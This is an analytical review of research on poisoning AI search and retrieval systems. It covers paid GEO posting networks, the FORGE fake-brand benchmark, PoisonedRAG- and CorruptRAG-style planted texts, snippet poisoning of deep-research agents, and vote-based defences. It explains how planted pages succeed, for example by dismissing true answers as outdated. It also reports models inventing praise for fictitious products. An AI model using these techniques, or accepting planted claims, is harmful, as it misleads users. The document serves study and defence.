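Tang and colleagues found that clients with long-running campaigns were named in 52% of answers to questions about their type of product, compared with 68% for a leading brand outside the network. Some clients also had genuine coverage, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the posts. If the posts were responsible, 52% would be an impressive result for small companies. Results varied widely by product. At least 79% of answers named the client in five categories, including exam preparation, but no more than 17% did in four others, including cat food and air conditioners.

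The network's share of the sources is just as hard to measure. Its own accounts wrote 4.5% of the pages the answers cited. The share rises to 20% when counting copies on other sites and every page that mentions the client, some of which were ordinary journalism.

Bicycles get plenty of genuine coverage, but one campaign still got its client's claims into some AI answers about them. Over two years, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles that named the client, a bicycle brand. Many described a supposed hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among manufacturers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked for a ranking of road bikes, Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it too. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

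After China Central Television exposed the business in March 2026, the country's internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI that named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. The number of accounts publishing paid posts each month did not fall, but Tang and colleagues found that headlines on Bilibili changed. The share of the network's promotional articles with ranking headlines like those shown in the broadcast dropped from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while headlines phrased as a buyer's question became more common.

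## Fake products and what the model already knows

When a planted page fails on a live AI search tool, it is often unclear whether the search missed the page or the model read it but relied on something else. Researchers can rule out a missed page by saving a set of search results, altering some of the pages on their own computers and giving the same set to every model. Every model then receives the altered pages, so the test measures only how the models use them. The method also keeps fake material off the public web.

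Luo and Chen built their benchmark, FORGE, this way. They found that models resisted fake phones much better than fake restaurants, which could mean that a model's prior knowledge makes it harder to mislead. Other experiments test that idea more directly.

### One brand swapped in ten saved pages

In April 2026, Luo and Chen searched the web for 225 kinds of product and service, 15 in each of 15 categories, such as routers, running shoes and barbecue restaurants in Shenzhen. They kept the first ten usable pages for each. On each page they altered, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and kept everything else the same, including the page's place in the results. They then gave the ten pages to twelve models and asked each model for five recommendations.

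In 99% of the fooled answers, the fake brand appeared in the numbered list of recommendations, so the fooled rate probably includes few answers that named the brand only to warn against it. When the models got the original pages, none of their 275 answers named a fake brand.

One request was for the five screen protectors most worth buying. Luo and Chen altered the top three pages to feature a nonexistent brand, Langyu, while the other seven still discussed real brands such as Shanmo. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Shanmo first and Langyu second. DeepSeek V4 Pro put Langyu first. OpenAI's o4-mini recommended Shanmo, Ugreen and other real brands and never mentioned Langyu, although it had the same ten pages.

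Langyu, like Ulvexa, is fictitious, but the user in this test never mentions it, so it has to compete with real brands for a place in the top five. Guerra and colleagues' users typed the planted term or claim into the question, which made the planted page much more relevant than anything else the search could return. A 30% fooled rate in FORGE is therefore harder to achieve than a 30% success rate in their experiment, except that FORGE inserts the fake page into the results, so the page doesn't have to rank there on its own.

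### What one page did

A single altered page had a large effect only when it came first. Even then, the fooled rate of 27% applies only to the two most susceptible models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R. Two of the other four models were at 2%, and the average for all six was 13%. The rates of 1% to 4% for lower positions are also averages, and GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral-3R still named the fake brand in 13% and 11% of tests when the altered page came third.

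Each of these single-model percentages is based on 45 products, so 27% means 12 answers. Luo and Chen ran this test only on open-weights models, which anyone can download, and only on digital products: phones and computers, home appliances, and electronics accessories. Models were hardest to fool in those three categories in the main test. A single page about a restaurant or a supplement might well succeed more than 27% of the time, but nobody has measured that with this method.

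The figures also apply only when the page already ranks first. If a publisher could get a page to the top of one search in a hundred, the fake brand would appear in about 0.3% of answers at a fooled rate of 27%.

### Phones and restaurants

For the main test, Luo and Chen altered the top three pages and used all 12 models and all 15 categories. The models named the fake brand in 42.7% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, at 13.3%, and Ministral-3R the highest, at 73.8%.

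Commercial models were not reliably safer than open-weights ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at 49.8%, compared with 31.1% for Alibaba's open-weights Qwen3.6-27B. Larger models weren't reliably safer than smaller ones either. Gemini 3.1 Pro named fake brands three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but among the three Qwen models, the smallest did worst. *MillStone* (2025) describes ConflictBank, an earlier dataset on which larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones from the same family. The Qwen results suggest that this isn't a general rule.

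The kind of product mattered about as much as the choice of model. The average fooled rate was 22.8% for phones and computers, 60% for supplements and 81.7% for dining. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the fake brand in three of 15 answers about phones and computers and in all 15 about dining.

Luo and Chen's explanation is that models have learned which companies make phones but have not firmly learned which restaurants in Shenzhen are good. They had no direct measure of what a model has learned, so they used agreement between models instead. They asked each of six models for five recommendations without giving it any pages to read. For each pair of models, they divided the number of brands that both named by the number of different brands that either named. If two models each name five brands and have three in common, they have named seven different brands, and the score is 3/7, or 0.43. J is the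 average score over all 15 pairs of models and all 15 products in a category. If the models always named the same brands, J would be 1.

The correlation between J and the fooled rate was −0.65, so models tended to be fooled less often in categories where they agreed more about the real brands. J accounts for about 42% of the variation in the fooled rate between categories. With only 15 categories, the correlation is very uncertain, and its standard 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to −0.9.

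### Knowledge or crowding

Even a precise correlation would not show that prior knowledge protected the model from fake products, because a model that had none and simply counted names would also have done worse on restaurants than on phones. A few famous companies make most phones, and their names recur in search results as well as in training data. In Luo and Chen's saved pages, ten results about phones or computers had 6.8 different main brands on average, while ten results about dining had 9.1. Hardly any restaurant was the main subject of two pages, so a fake one that was the main subject of three had more support than any real competitor.

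An appendix to the study gives this explanation some support. For four of the models, Luo and Chen compared two possible predictors of the fooled rate in each category. The number of different real brands in the pages was a better predictor (average correlation 0.69, ignoring the sign) than how closely a model's own recommendations matched those of other models (0.57). They conclude that the number of brands is the main driver, but the two predictors overlap too much to rule out a separate effect of knowledge.

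A repeat of the test in English also counts against the idea that a model's existing knowledge protects it from being fooled. The average fooled rate for phones and other digital devices was 43%, compared with 23% in the matching Chinese category, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 7% to 70%. Google's model probably doesn't have knowledge of fewer phone brands in English. The order of the categories did stay the same, though, with skincare at 58% and San Francisco restaurants at 87%. The English test also used only ten products per category and different pages, so the pages may explain some of the increase.

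In a test like this, a model may have learned that Ugreen makes screen protectors and can recommend them as a real alternative, but nothing it has learned contradicts the page's claims about Langyu. New brands appear all the time, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence of a fake.

### A page against a known fact

More direct tests of knowledge use text that contradicts a model's training, and their early results seemed to conflict. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the names in passages, much as Luo and Chen later replaced brands, and models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2023, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed about 96% of them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports both figures and attributes the gap to clues left in the altered passages, which still describe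 the original person or place. Other early work found that models' knowledge was weakest for obscure subjects (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) and that wrong text could override what a model knew (ClashEval, 2024).

A similar gap appears within FORGE. On a subset of the products, Luo and Chen replaced the whole text of the top three pages with invented reviews, and the average fooled rate was 78%, compared with 38% for swapping the brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, naming fewer fake brands when the whole page was invented. People who plant pages usually write the whole text, so the main FORGE results may understate how convincing a real planted page would be. When Luo and Chen instead added a paragraph about the fake brand and left the real brands on the page, the average rate was 25%.

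Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 facts, mostly about films, books and similar works, and used Wikipedia page views to sort the subjects into obscure, middling and well-known. The models answered each question first on its own, then after a sentence that stated a wrong answer. Four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, repeated the wrong answer at least 94% of the time, even for well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick repeated it 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% for well-known ones. Some of the wrong answers it didn't repeat were absurd, such as the claim that an Assyrian king was the father of US senator Rand Paul. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models rely on their own knowledge more often when a passage is implausible.

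Popularity mattered more when a model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to the wrong answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of well-known ones, and Claude's figures were almost the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both groups. AI search tools normally read pages before answering, which is closer to the first version of the test, where popularity hardly protected most models.

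These rates overstate how easily the models are misled. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had only a wrong guess or no real knowledge to weigh against the sentence, and following it was sensible. The instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models repeated the wrong answer between 6% and 12% of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models repeated it every time. Google's rule for AI Overviews was much closer to the second instruction, which may help explain the advice to eat rocks.

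Popularity may not be the best predictor of how strongly a model's existing knowledge resists contradiction. The keynote talk *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that another property, which Jeripity Venkata describes as how prone a fact is to change, predicted resistance better and more consistently across models. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect among the 450 facts, but nearly all of them are permanent.

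The best evidence that prior knowledge protects models from accepting false claims comes from Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed models short news reports of false claims and asked whether each claim was true. Some claims were about invented people, whom no model could know anything about, and others contradicted established facts. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

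| Model | Invented person, one report | Invented person, three copies | Known fact, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 16% |

With no report to read, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims about invented people and at most 7% of those about known facts. The last two columns use the same number of reports and differ only in whether the model has prior knowledge that contradicts them. That knowledge cut the acceptance rate by more than two-thirds for every model in the table. FORGE couldn't make this comparison because its product categories differ in their pages as well as in how familiar their brands are.

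Prior knowledge protects models from false claims, but it also makes them resist true new information, including the up-to-date information that people use AI search to get. When Metales and colleagues presented genuine changes to facts the models had already learned, the models accepted them about as rarely as the false claims.

Known facts held up much better in Metales and colleagues' test than in Jeripity Venkata's, where a single sentence overturned nearly all of them. Most of the models differed, and so did the task. Metales and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, while Jeripity Venkata asked a question and supplied an answer, which is closer to how people usually use AI search. Rates also vary widely among tests of the second kind, so the exact wording and the choice of facts matter. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), models kept to their own answers on simple facts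 13.4% of the time, and more often when a question required several steps of reasoning.

### When several sources agree

The first two columns of the table show how much repetition can increase acceptance. The three reports were word-for-word copies attributed to different outlets, so they contained no more evidence than one. Even so, acceptance rose from 21% to 90% for phi4 and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, a smaller model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate could hardly rise because it was already very high with a single report.

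Acceptance also depended on who published the copies. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, but only 76% of those that appeared in identical copies. It evidently responded to signs of copying, though different wording doesn't make reports independent, since one person can write all three. Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and Metales and colleagues could not fully explain why.

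A repeated claim can also outweigh one from a more credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weights models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference. The same weakness may have helped the false airline phone numbers.

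In FORGE, the fooled rate rose steadily as Luo and Chen altered more of the ten pages. The figures below cover the same six models and digital products as the single-page test.

| Altered pages | Average fooled rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 36% | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 7 | 61% | 36% | 91% |
| 10 | 78% | 44% | 100% |

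Part of this rise comes from the loss of competition, because each alteration gave the fake brand another page and took one from a real brand. A publisher who plants a second page does not delete anyone else's, so the effect would probably be smaller. Even when all ten pages featured the fake brand, Qwen3.6-27B left it out of more than half of its answers. The pages still mentioned other real brands, and the model could also have drawn on its own knowledge.

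### Reasoning and invented praise

Luo and Chen found that two models named the fake brand more often when they wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. They ran both models on all 225 products with reasoning switched on and then off. Qwen3.5-9B named the fake brand in 56.9% of answers with reasoning and 38.7% without. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the figures were 80.4% and 71.6%. Luo and Chen conclude that reasoning itself makes models more vulnerable.

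That conclusion is less certain than it looks. In the main test, the same two models had fooled rates of 45.8% and 73.3% on the same products with the same number of altered pages. Luo and Chen don't explain why the rates with reasoning were higher the second time. Using the main test's rates instead shrinks the effect of reasoning from 18 percentage points to seven for Qwen and from nine to under two for GLM. The direction may still be right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and both models are fairly small.

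Across the six open-weights models, answers that named the fake brand typically followed about 1,400 characters of reasoning. When a model mentioned the brand and then rejected it, the reasoning was typically about 8,000 characters long. So turning reasoning on seemed to hurt, yet the longest reasoning went with the best results. Luo and Chen suggest that a little reasoning leads a model to engage with the evidence, but only sustained scrutiny exposes the fake. Alternatively, a model may write more because it has already noticed something odd.

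Models also praised the fake products in terms that the altered pages did not contain. Claude Opus 4.7 said Langyu was "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese forum for programmers) and had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. Luo and Chen searched the answers for 14 phrases of this kind and found them 1.5 to 11 times as often in fooled answers as in others. They checked the praise for Langyu only against the three altered pages, so some of it may have come from descriptions of real brands on the other seven pages.

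Wherever it came from, the praise makes the answer more dangerous than the page, because a reader who distrusts one unfamiliar website may be reassured to hear that a whole community recommends the product. Because of this praise, a marker can also miss some of the most persuasive parts of an answer.

### Moving a real business to first place

FORGE tests a simple swap and doesn't search for the most persuasive version of a page. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested repeated revisions. They asked two Claude models for recommendations, such as the best hotels in a European capital, and saved the pages the models found. They then chose a real business that was missing from the answer or near the bottom of it. An automated system revised one page up to 20 times, receiving the model's new answer after each attempt, while the other pages stayed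 the same.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 answers based on the original pages. When Caville and colleagues gave the successful pages to the models again in new sessions, the business came first in 80.5% of answers. The rate was 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.

The overall success rate of 50% overstates an attacker's chances. A quarter of the trials used only methods that had done well in earlier ones, and without those trials the rate was 43%. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. An ordinary publisher could edit a page 20 times, but would have to wait for a crawler to return after each edit, and the competing pages would change in the meantime. Some of the edits also contained instructions to the model, which makes them prompt injection rather than false evidence. The trials covered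 only four requests, so they amount to far fewer than 124 independent tests.

Still, these requests were about hotels, restaurants and tours, and the models had an average of about 14 pages to read for each. Once a page is among the sources, a determined editor can sometimes overcome competition from many other pages. The experiment did not test whether the edited pages would have stayed in the results of a live search.

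### Research tools that read many pages

Deep research tools plan an investigation, run many searches and write a long report, which gives them more chances to find a contradiction. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two such tools, each with three different models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, they invented a false conclusion and added supporting documents to the material the tool could search. One task asked how to model an electric field in a chemistry simulation, and the false documents described a feature the software does not have.

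None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without the false documents, but 54.7% did when one document was available. This happened even though the models could recognize the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues had kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, including the three that then ran the research tools. As in the experiments on known facts, a model does much better when it is asked to check a claim than when it comes across the same claim during another task.

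Two of the results differ sharply from FORGE. Placing the false documents at the top of the search results led to adoption in 66.2% of reports, compared with 64.5% at the bottom, so rank hardly mattered. The number of documents also made little difference, as adoption peaked at 61% with three and was 58.3% with five. The type of question probably explains the difference from FORGE. A model asked for five screen protectors can fill its list from the first few pages, and every extra mention helps Langyu against its rivals. But if only one document offers an answer to a narrow technical question, a tool that reads widely will use it wherever it appears, and a second copy adds little.

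Timing had a much larger effect. When the false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 85.5% when they appeared just before the tool wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that evidence from later searches can displace the false claim, as competing pages can in an ordinary search.

The single-document figure of 54.7% applies to documents that looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. In tests with up to three documents, adoption fell from 61% for papers to 37.5% for forum-style posts. Institutional prestige mattered more with Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the supposed source was prestigious and in 8% when it was obscure. However, in those tests Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents as files because they could not alter Google's search results.

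## Whether one text can steer well-covered or many related questions

Planted pages have mostly succeeded on subjects that few other pages cover. But security researchers have reported success rates above 90% on ordinary trivia questions, such as which country hosted the first football World Cup. Thousands of web pages answer that question correctly, and models learn the answer in training. If one planted text can still change the answer, even questions that aren't narrow may be easy to steer.

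### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described the attack that much of the later work builds on. The researchers attacked three closed collections, which are fixed sets of texts that a system searches instead of the live web. Two held 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and the third held 8.8 million passages from web pages that Bing had found. For each collection, the researchers picked 100 factual questions from a standard set (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO), chose a wrong answer to each question, and added five texts supporting it. Software then gave the model the five passages that best matched the question.

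The attacker in this test knew the questions but could not see the collection or query the model. Success rates across eight models ranged from 88% to 99%. With a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rate was still at least 94%.

However, PoisonedRAG planted five texts for five retrieval slots, and they filled about nine-tenths of the slots or more, so the model usually had no genuine passage to read. This in effect turned a well-covered question into a data void. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a planted page does when competing with genuine ones.

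*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows the attacker only one text per question. In its method, CorruptRAG, the text presents the correct answer as out of date. The attacker has to know the question and its correct answer, but nothing about the collection, the model or the retrieval software. Given such texts, GPT-4o mini answered that Brazil hosted and won the first World Cup (it was Uruguay) and that the center of heredity in a cell is the mitochondrion.

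AuthChain (Chang and colleagues, 2025) supports the wrong answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its own method, which invents events that supposedly changed the answer. In these tests, both methods used one text per question and had no access to the target system. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets models that reason before they answer. Its attacker could query the target system, see its reasoning and retrieved documents, and revise the planted text over up to three rounds.

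All five tests used 100 questions from each of the same three sets.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | Genuine passages in the collection | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Four GPT models, up to GPT-4o | 84–98% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Four small Llama and Qwen models | 53–83% |
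| ToxicRAG | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Four small Llama and Qwen models | 61–91% |
| AdversarialCoT | 1 | Wikipedia and Bing passages | Qwen3 and GLM4.5 | 52–80% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the conditions differ too much. Lu and colleagues added 100 planted texts to each of their small collections, so nearly half of the texts in the Natural Questions collection were planted. Their results also varied between runs with the same settings. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded in 88% of cases in the main test and 71% in another. When Lu and colleagues ran CorruptRAG, it succeeded in 28% to 77% of cases, well below the rates its inventors had reported with larger models. AdversarialCoT depended heavily on the revisions, as its first drafts succeeded in only 21% to 47% of cases.

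### Why these rates do not carry over to the web

In all of these experiments, the researchers put their texts straight into the collection, whereas a web page has to get into a search engine's index first.

The retrieval software also scored each passage only by how well it matched the question. Unlike a real ranking system, it didn't take into account who had published the passage, how old it was or whether anyone linked to it. A text written for one question can easily score higher than a Wikipedia article on that measure. This probably explains why PoisonedRAG did as well against 21 million passages as against 2.7 million, since most of the extra passages were about something else.

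Knowing the question helped the attack a great deal. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of each planted text matched to the question, the share of planted texts that the software retrieved fell from 96% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 36% on MS MARCO, though it hardly changed on HotpotQA. Rewording the question gave much less protection. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions and the planted texts stayed the same, PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 79% to 93% of cases.

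The instructions also made the models easier to mislead. Zou and colleagues told each model to answer from the supplied passages, and to say that it didn't know if they contained no answer. In effect, this told the models to set aside facts they had already learned, such as who hosted the first World Cup. Jeripity Venkata's models did worst under a similar instruction.

The questions were also less well covered than they look. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. A fact that thousands of web pages report may appear in only one or two passages of a closed collection, so questions that are broad on the web are closer to narrow ones in the collection.

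### When genuine passages are present

A model's behavior after reading a planted text is more relevant to the web, because AI search also has to choose between conflicting sources. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were planted.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
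| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted text among four genuine passages succeeded about half the time. If the model had simply chosen the answer that most passages supported, one text would rarely have outweighed four, but many of the genuine passages were probably irrelevant and supported no answer.

The CorruptRAG paper tested its attack against stronger competition by adding five correct texts per question to the collection and letting GPT-4o mini read ten passages. A single PoisonedRAG text, which just asserts the wrong answer, had succeeded in 69% to 83% of cases without the extra texts, but succeeded in 1% to 17% with them. CorruptRAG still succeeded in 72% to 81% of cases with the extra texts.

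Genuine pages can protect an answer very well, but much less so if the planted page gives a reason to dismiss them. The genuine texts stated the correct answer without addressing the supposed correction. Most web pages would have the same weakness because they predate the claim. A page that debunks the claim should protect the answer better, but none of these experiments included one.

Having the model read more passages does not reliably stop the attack. When Zou and colleagues let the model read 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, the five planted texts still succeeded in 41% of cases. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 passages and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It succeeded in 87% of cases on HotpotQA and in 64% and 67% on the other two sets. They also used a different collection, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

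Song and colleagues measured separately how often the software retrieved the planted text and how often the model then adopted its answer. After the revisions, the software retrieved the text for 91% to 97% of questions, and the model adopted its answer in 54% to 83% of those cases. In a closed collection, then, the main obstacle is getting the model to adopt the planted answer. On the web, the software often doesn't retrieve the planted page in the first place.

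### One comment for a whole cluster of questions

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech examined whether a comment on one popular page could influence the answers to many related questions. They used real Google results instead of a closed collection.

They ran 176 questions through three open-source research tools, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used GPT-4o mini to write their reports. The questions fell into 11 clusters of 11 to 33 questions each, on topics such as brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrencies and how to cancel Comcast's internet service. User-generated sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the tools retrieved, and the same pages came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a Dyson.

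For each tool and cluster, the researchers picked the user-generated page that the tool retrieved most often. Whenever the search returned that page, their software added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract shown with a search result, so they posted nothing online. In one case, the page was a Reddit thread about food in Austin, and the extra words recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's report then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and listed it beside real restaurants.

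| Tool | Page reached the tool | Report named the fake | Report named the fake, if the page reached the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The study's abstract gives the figures in the last column, 38% to 51%, as the share of reports affected. Over all runs, the share was 22% to 37%. That is still a lot for a dozen words on one page, especially since many of the questions, such as those about antivirus software and dating apps, have plenty of competing pages.

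The clusters mostly contain different ways to ask the same question. The researchers started with a query such as "best mexican food near Austin" and had a language model reword it ten times. The largest cluster combined three starting queries, all about canceling Comcast's service or finding its phone number. PoisonedRAG's planted texts also worked on reworded questions, but when Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the texts changed none of the answers. Those questions were random, so neither study shows how far one planted text's influence extends to related topics.

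The simulated attacker also had some unrealistic advantages. The researchers chose each page after seeing which one the tool had retrieved most often for those questions, and they could see at least 80% of the questions when they wrote the text. They also assumed that the new words would appear in the snippet. A search engine might well choose different words from a long thread, particularly if the comment is near the bottom.

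A second test dealt with the last problem by giving the tools whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with a planted text of about 130 words at the end. The researchers altered three pages per cluster. When at least one altered page reached the tool, the fake appeared in the report 30% to 53% of the time. In the equivalent test with three altered snippets, the rate was 42% to 62%, even though the planted text was only a tenth as long. Surrounding a planted comment with genuine ones seems to weaken its effect only slightly.

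The researchers could not run the attack on commercial tools without posting fake material online, but they checked where those tools' links led for the same 176 questions. User-generated sites received 12% of the links from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. A Reddit comment may therefore be much less likely to influence OpenAI's tool, although a page can affect a report without being linked.

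### Borrowing the rank of an existing thread

A new page on a broad subject has to outrank thousands of others, but a comment in a popular thread is on a page that already outranks them. FORGE found that a single altered page rarely worked when it ranked below first place, which makes high-ranking threads especially valuable.

Something like this has already happened by accident. Google's advice to put glue on pizza came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, according to the Cornell Tech researchers.

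People may also be doing it deliberately. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread on r/biohackers in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app. After others had replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. A moderator eventually deleted the thread, believing the app's makers were behind it.

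The moderator's intervention points to a risk that the simulation left out. The people who control a thread can remove a comment before a search engine revisits the page. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech did not measure how long planted comments survive. But a 13-word comment praising a restaurant looks much like a real recommendation, so moderators may have no reason to delete it.

### Whether retrieval or belief gets harder

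The best evidence on this comes from a further test in the Cornell Tech study. The researchers collected 460 questions about supplements and experimental drugs from Reddit posts and put them to Co-STORM. The questions varied far more than the rewordings in the main test, and this cut retrieval of the planted text from 61% of runs to 22%. When the tool did retrieve the text, its report named a nonexistent compound almost as often as in the main test, 46% of the time compared with 51%. Across all 460 questions, 10% of the reports named the compound.

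The subjects also changed, so variety may not explain the whole drop. Many of these drugs have little reliable research behind them, which may have kept the tools likely to accept the page's claims. In the main test, none of the tools retrieved the chosen page for questions about weight-loss supplements. The researchers suggest that sources such as health authorities dominate those results. If so, plentiful genuine coverage kept the page from being retrieved.

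Belief depended more on what the claim was about. When the planted words reached Co-STORM, it named the invented brunch restaurant in eight of nine reports (89%) and the invented dating app in 73%, but the invented cryptocurrency in only 30%. STORM never named the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are less likely to accept an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown roadside-assistance company. Co-STORM named a fake alternative to a Roomba or a Dyson in 14% of reports, perhaps because the user had asked about those two products. Most clusters had only 11 questions, so these percentages are based on few reports.

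A planted page should therefore become harder to retrieve as almost any question broadens, unless the publisher can add the claim to a page that already ranks well. Getting the model to accept the claim becomes harder mainly when the additional pages, or what the model learned in training, contradict it. A false date for a famous event faces both obstacles. An invented restaurant in a list of recommendations mostly has to be retrieved, since no genuine page will mention that it doesn't exist. Both obstacles probably contributed to the low citation rate for Liu and colleagues' debated question, but no experiment has yet broadened a question in stages on live AI search and measured retrieval and acceptance separately.

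## What platforms and users can do, and why narrow questions are harder to protect

Many defenses that researchers have proposed look for agreement among sources. This works well for a question such as who hosted the first football World Cup, because the genuine pages agree and outnumber a planted one. But a narrow question may have only one source, which leaves nothing to compare it with, whether it is true or false.

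### A vote among ten pages and a vote of one

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense called RobustRAG, which stops a planted page from affecting how the model reads the other pages. Software divides the retrieved passages into groups, and the model answers the question separately for each group, so a planted passage can spoil only one of these answers, however persuasive it is. In one version, the software counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards keywords that appear in few of them. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

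Suppose a search about the World Cup returns ten pages, and nine name Uruguay while a planted one names Brazil. If the model reads each page separately, Uruguay wins by nine votes to one. A planted page that dismisses the right answer as out of date, as CorruptRAG's texts do, still gets only one vote.

Suppose a search about Ulvexa returns the promoter's page and nine irrelevant ones. The model answers "I don't know" nine times and "it's safe" once. If the software ignores the nine, the false claim wins by one vote to none. If it requires at least two matching votes, the parent gets no answer, which is a good result in this case. But the rule would also throw out a true answer found on only one page, such as a small manufacturer's instructions for an old sewing machine.

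| Pages that answer the question | Most votes wins | At least two votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 genuine, 1 planted | True answer | True answer |
| 1 genuine, 1 planted | Tie | No answer |
| 1 planted | False answer | No answer |
| 1 genuine | True answer | No answer |
| 2 planted | False answer | False answer |

A lone planted page and a lone genuine page each count as one vote, so no method of counting votes can accept one and reject the other. Requiring two votes would reject both, and a publisher could get around the rule by planting a second page.

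Xiang and colleagues say the problem is solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not answer accurately from the passages alone. They assume the model's prior knowledge doesn't help, and they don't rely on a page's rank or date, since an attacker can manipulate both. Their main tests allowed one malicious passage in ten.

The method works well where the assumption holds. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an undefended system. It could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the attacker wrote. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

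Later methods have the same difficulty with a single source. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), designed for web search, compares answers from different pages in pairs and looks for a large set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. It uses search rank to choose between competing sets, which could settle a tie between one genuine page and one planted page. But on a narrow question, the planted page may well rank first, and if no other page addresses the subject, none contradicts it. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small samples from the retrieved passages and merges them into a single context before the model answers. Its default test has one planted passage among eight.

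### Four defenses against fake brands

Luo and Chen tested four defenses on FORGE, their benchmark of saved search results, with a fake brand swapped into the top three pages. They consider none ready to use.

The simplest defense was an extra instruction telling the model to be skeptical of unfamiliar brands without enough support from several independent sources, and to rank them lower or leave them out. Across all 12 models, the fooled rate rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points, from 43% to 53%. It rose by an average of 24 points for the six commercial models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 40% to 84%, and fell by about three points for the six open-weights models.

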